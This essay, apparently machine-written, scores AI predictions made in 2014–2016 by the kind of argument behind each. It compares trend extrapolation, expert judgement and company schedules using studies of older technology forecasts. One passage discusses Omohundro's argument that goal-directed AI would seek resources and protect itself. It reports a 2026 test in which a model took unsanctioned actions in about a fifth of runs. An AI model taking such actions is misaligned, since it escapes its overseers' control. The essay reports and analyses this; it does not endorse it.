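A forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that people who were serious about their data would back it up online, to computers in other cities. His reason was that a home backup would take thousands of floppy disks. In a 2022 review of well-known futurists' predictions, the programmer Dan Luu pointed out that tape and larger portable disks already existed, and that people back up online because it is convenient. Since so many AI outcomes of the past decade share a cause, a forecaster's reasons may be a better guide to the next forecast than a count of past successes.

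### Six kinds of argument

Most of the claims from 2014–2016 rest on one of six kinds of argument. The table gives one scored claim for each.

| Kind of argument | Claim | Verdict | Did the reason hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Brundage, May 2016: the best median Atari score would be about 190–250% of a professional tester's by December | Right, low confidence | Partly |
| Abilities that machines lack | AI100, 2016: uses of AI would stay specialised up to 2030 | Too late | No, it described 2016 well but failed within about six years |
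| Earlier AI disappointments | White House council, 2016: no general AI within 20 years | Still open | Weakly, since old failures say little about new methods |
| Company schedule | Ford, 2016: fully self-driving vehicles in 2021 | Too early | No |
| What a goal-directed system would do | Omohundro in 2008 and Russell in 2014: capable agents would take harmful steps that nobody asked for | Right | Mostly |
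| Plain intuition | Hinton, 2016: deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years | Too early | Only for some kinds of image |

Miles Brundage made his Atari forecast by plotting the best scores up to April 2016 and drawing a straight line and an exponential curve through them. In January 2017 he judged the forecast about right, because two new DeepMind results lay near the bottom and the top of his range. A year later, however, he put the best result of 2016 at about 150%, and the forecast came true only if one counts results from programs that engineers tuned separately for each game, the best of which was about 250%.

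He gave no probability for that forecast, but he did for the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. He thought AlphaGo had a 65% chance of winning, and that there was a 90% chance the score would be 4–1 or 5–0, whoever won. AlphaGo won 4–1, so the two forecasts get Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.01.

The argument about goal-directed systems held up well on whether something would happen, but it included no date. Armstrong and colleagues divided Steve Omohundro's version into a weak claim, that an AI with an ordinary goal could come to seek resources and protect itself, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. In 2014 they considered the weak claim almost certainly true but doubted the strong one, partly because many people, who also have goals, turn down power and money. The incidents of 2026 support the weak claim. In the British test, with the misuse filters off, Claude Mythos 5 took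 unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs. That rate is far too high to ignore, but it doesn't establish the strong claim.

Ford's date was hardly an argument. A company schedule reflects what managers plan to attempt and what they want investors to believe, and it may not include any estimate of how hard the remaining problems are.

### What studies of older forecasts found

Several researchers have checked large sets of old technology forecasts against what happened. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts were for ten or more years ahead and covered technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. She could establish what had happened for 435 of them and analysed 423.

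A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait on either side, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The time ratio (the predicted wait divided by the actual wait) could therefore be anything from about 0.77 to 1.43. Brad Templeton's forecast of robotaxis in London, at about 0.9, would pass. The ten-year forecast for Go, at 5.5, and Elon Musk's two-year forecast for autonomous cars, at 0.18 or less, would fail. Mullins left out forecasts with words like "perhaps", so she wouldn't have scored the AI100 panel's forecast of robot hands in the home "perhaps around 2025".

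Forecasts based on trends, whether numerical or descriptive, were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Every method did better than uninformed guessing, and events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. But Mullins reached no verdict on 43% of the usable forecasts, and the ones she could check may have been easier to get right. Her client, Open Philanthropy, had chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour. She could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, and Open Philanthropy later called the results "difficult to learn from".

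*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study from the same consultancy, covered about 300 technology forecasts. It found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The AI claims fit the finding about experts fairly well. The Go programmers who wrote that machines would "eventually" match the grandmasters were right, and so were LeCun, Bengio and Hinton about learning without labels, but neither group gave a date.

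Computing seems to have been easier to forecast than most fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technologies that they expected by the year 2000 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Albright (2002) reported that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in every other field. He attributed this to rising capabilities and falling costs, trends that were already visible in 1967 and continued. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Those forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and clearly more accurate about gathering and processing information than about physical effects.

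Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists all three studies among evaluations with serious limitations. For example, forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and it is hard to know afterwards which forecasts seemed obvious at the time. The pattern also did not hold in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose forecasts about text and mathematics were at least as bad as those about robots, but erred in the opposite direction.

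### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky reported on the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they thought a lot about the future but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb Research, a small firm, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers those that looked at least 30 years ahead.

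| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought this was fine for casual remarks about the distant future, especially since many of Asimov's predictions were not obvious. In 1964, for instance, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

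Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher conclusion. He scored Dixon at 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. Most of the others had made too few clear predictions to score.

Part of the disagreement is about how to score predictions. Luu counts a near miss as a miss and won't score a sentence that says something "may well" happen, whereas Arb marked one such sentence as right. But the last column of the table shows that near misses alone can't explain the gap, and Luu accepts that the three writers would still do significantly better than his futurists under his rules.

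Kurzweil is the only person both of them discuss, and his score varies widely with the scoring method. A review he commissioned credited him with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge the 172 statements about 2009 in his 1999 book, and 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". Luu used a different list and counted four of 59 predictions as correct, or 7%.

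In a later assessment, volunteers voted on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky used the share of all votes that were "true", about 12%. Luu averaged the votes on each prediction, and only three of 105 came out as "true". Luu is right that pooling the votes is a poor method when volunteers can skip questions, but his alternative is strict, since two firm dissenters among ten voters are enough to keep a prediction out of the top category.

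Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he was answering the objection that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. A 40% success rate on hard questions is enough to answer that objection. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust, and 40% may be too low for that. Karnofsky had a reason to prefer a favorable verdict, and Luu accused him of rounding up. But Luu's evidence about which methods work is weaker than his evidence about which don't. He picked his successful forecasters from memory, and one of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, won all 23 of his bets mostly by betting against other people's wild claims.

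Karnofsky distinguishes being wrong from being too sure. About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's technology forecasts came true, but Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy read them as claiming 90–95% confidence. At 90%, their Brier score would be 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Giving every forecast a 45% chance would also have scored about 0.25.

### Famous AI predictions and the history of hype

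Armstrong and colleagues examined five well-known cases from AI. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, proposed that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of language or the importance of context. The Dartmouth plan would have seemed much more credible at the time, because its organisers were the best experts available and had already solved problems that looked similar. But Dreyfus turned out to be right about the next few decades, largely for the reasons he gave.

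Dreyfus then went too far by concluding that no work possible at the time would lead directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital machines. Today's language models are digital programs, and they handle ambiguity and context well. He correctly identified what was missing in 1965, but he couldn't infer from that whether somebody would find it.

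Armstrong and colleagues extracted a forecast from the discussion around John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a program can understand anything. The forecast was that programs built from neatly labelled symbols were missing something and would not succeed. It was right, though that doesn't settle the philosophical question. Armstrong and colleagues also advised giving more weight to Kurzweil's model of steady exponential growth in computing than to his judgement. Their general conclusion was that predictions from explicit models beat expert intuition. Five hand-picked cases are weak evidence for this, but it is consistent with Mullins's larger sample.

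The White House council and many other sceptics argued from past failures instead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked how well the history supports this argument. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s mostly concerned expert systems, programs that did one narrow job for a company, such as configuring orders for new computers. On his reading, there was one great wave of false hope about human-level AI, which is a weaker reason to discount new forecasts than a long series of failures would be.

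Some of the evidence against the early optimists is also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained at least one basic error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

Still, the record of past forecasts justifies some skepticism about predicted dates for human-level AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. Both periods had ended by 2022, so nearly six in ten predictions were too early, even though the survey came near the end of the hype. But this skepticism about dates doesn't extend to other questions, and it gave the White House council no reason to expect that each application would keep needing its own methods.

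### Did trends beat judgement?

Brundage's forecasts for 2017 allow a small but fair test of trend extrapolation against other reasoning, because he made both kinds of forecast at the same time and stated probabilities. He made three forecasts about Atari scores by extending lines on a graph. By his own account, he relied on a few optimistic experts for *Montezuma's Revenge* and speech recognition, and on the popularity of the subject for transfer learning.

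| Basis | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 80%, 60% and 60%, all true | 0.12 |
| Optimistic experts or a popular subject | 70%, 60% and 70%, all false | 0.45 |

By his scoring, the trends did much better. If the forecasts are conditioned on equal computing power, however, all three Atari forecasts fail, and the trends' average also drops to 0.45. The line on his graph reflected larger budgets as well as better methods, and it held because companies kept spending.

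Budgets also drove the most important trend of the decade, the growth in computing power used to train the largest models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats such trends as one of the few inputs with predictive value, since they follow from the economics of hardware. But the best-known chart of this growth, which showed a doubling every 3.5 months, appeared only in 2018, too late for the forecasters of 2016. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) showed the chart to experts and asked how likely the trend was to continue for five or ten years. Five years at that rate would have multiplied the computing power used in training runs by about 145,000. Growth since then has been closer to four- or fivefold a year, or roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times in five years, so anyone who extended the chart would have correctly predicted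 continued growth but greatly overestimated it.

Some trends that people watched in 2016 were poor guides to later progress. Fast progress on games may have misled the researchers surveyed that year, and Google's self-driving cars seemed to be improving just as quickly. According to the company's reports to California's regulator, its cars drove an average of about 1,200 miles between test-driver takeovers in 2015 and about 5,100 in 2016. If that distance had kept quadrupling every year, it would have reached 1.3 million miles by 2020, but it was actually about 30,000.

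Older futurists made the same mistake. In 1970 Alvin Toffler pointed to the rising speed of travel, which was about to level off. Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. Luu advises learning what keeps a trend going before extending it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because many companies were working to sustain it. The car figures do badly because Google could have changed them just by testing on harder roads.

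A measured trend is a good guide to its next few values. In the forecasting tournament that began in 2022, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. But choosing which trend to follow takes judgement, and in 2016 few people chose the amount of text and computing power used to train language models.

### Short and long horizons

The studies disagree about whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. The consultancy's 2011–12 work found that technology forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, but Mullins's 2018 study found no difference in accuracy between horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and longer. Her scoring rule may have hidden a difference, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

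Claims from 2014–2016 with short horizons often did worse. Musk's forecast of two years, Baidu's of three and Ford's of five were all too early, while Templeton's of thirteen came close. This is partly because companies made most of the short promises, and partly because a longer horizon gives a technology more time to arrive. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, it has a 27% chance of arriving within three years (1 − 0.9³) and a 65% chance within ten. For the same reason, a prediction that something won't arrive is safer over a short horizon. The AI100 panel's statement that machines with lasting goals were unlikely "in the near future" was safe after five years but disputable after ten.

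### "No known method does this"

Arguments that a capability was far off because nobody knew how to build it held up much better for driving than for language. In 2016 nobody knew how to build a system that could take on any written task, or a car that could drive anywhere. Ten years later, language models can take on a wide range of written tasks, while robotaxis still operate only in areas their owners have mapped.

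One reason is that driving has to be more reliable than writing. Training lowers a system's average error, which is good enough for a lot of writing because a person can throw away a bad paragraph and ask for another, but a car has to handle rare events correctly the first time. If, for illustration, ten times as much data halved the error rate, getting from one error in ten to one in a hundred would take about 2,000 times as much data, and getting from one in a hundred to one in a million would take more than ten trillion times as much.

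The cautious forecasts about cars also rested partly on practical obstacles. Chris Urmson pointed to weather and difficult roads, and RAND researchers calculated how many miles it would take to show that a car was safe. No single discovery removes the need to drive those miles. The case against general language systems depended more on the lack of a method, which a single paper could supply. Google researchers described the transformer nine months after the AI100 panel reported.

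Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind", which needs steady work and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea and is much harder to predict. Their 2014 example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Language also seemed to need insight in 2016, but after the transformer, much of the remaining progress came from grind, as companies added data and computing power. In November 2026, a mathematician working with one of the resulting models solved the Riemann hypothesis.

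### Moravec's observation

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than see and move like small children. As Armstrong and colleagues put it, high-level reasoning needs very little computation, while basic sensing and movement need enormous amounts. Herbert Simon had expected something similar in 1960. Sceptics often quote his prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage, which Muehlhauser quotes in full, he wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings and in some face-to-face services.

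The observation becomes testable if stated as a prediction about pairs of tasks. Machines should manage a task that takes people years of study before one that nearly every adult does without much effort.

| Easy for people | Hard for people | Which machines managed first | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry at a shop assistant's speed | Putnam problems | Putnam problems | Yes |
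| Ordinary household chores | College-level exam questions | Exam questions | Yes |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Publishable theorems | Photographs | No |
| Understanding clear speech | Publishable theorems | Speech | No |
| Holding a conversation | Publishable theorems | Conversation | No |

Other pairs would give a different count, but the rule fairly clearly works for manual tasks and fails for vision, hearing and conversation. Andrew Ng's one-second rule did well on photographs and speech but not on physical tasks.

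The rule has held up better than the reason given for it, which was that high-level reasoning needs little computation. The systems that now prove theorems came out of some of the largest training runs ever attempted, so reasoning has taken a lot of computation, at least with this approach. Robots seem to be held back more by a shortage of data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning and conversation, but there are very few recordings of the forces in people's fingers during tasks such as folding a shirt.

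Even so, the rule would have helped the researchers surveyed in 2016. They gave AI a 55% chance of handling laundry within ten years and a 5% chance of handling the Putnam competition. Swapping the two numbers would have improved their average Brier score from 0.60 to 0.10. The rule would have misled them about conversation, because ChatGPT appeared almost four years before a model began proving research-level theorems by the hundred.
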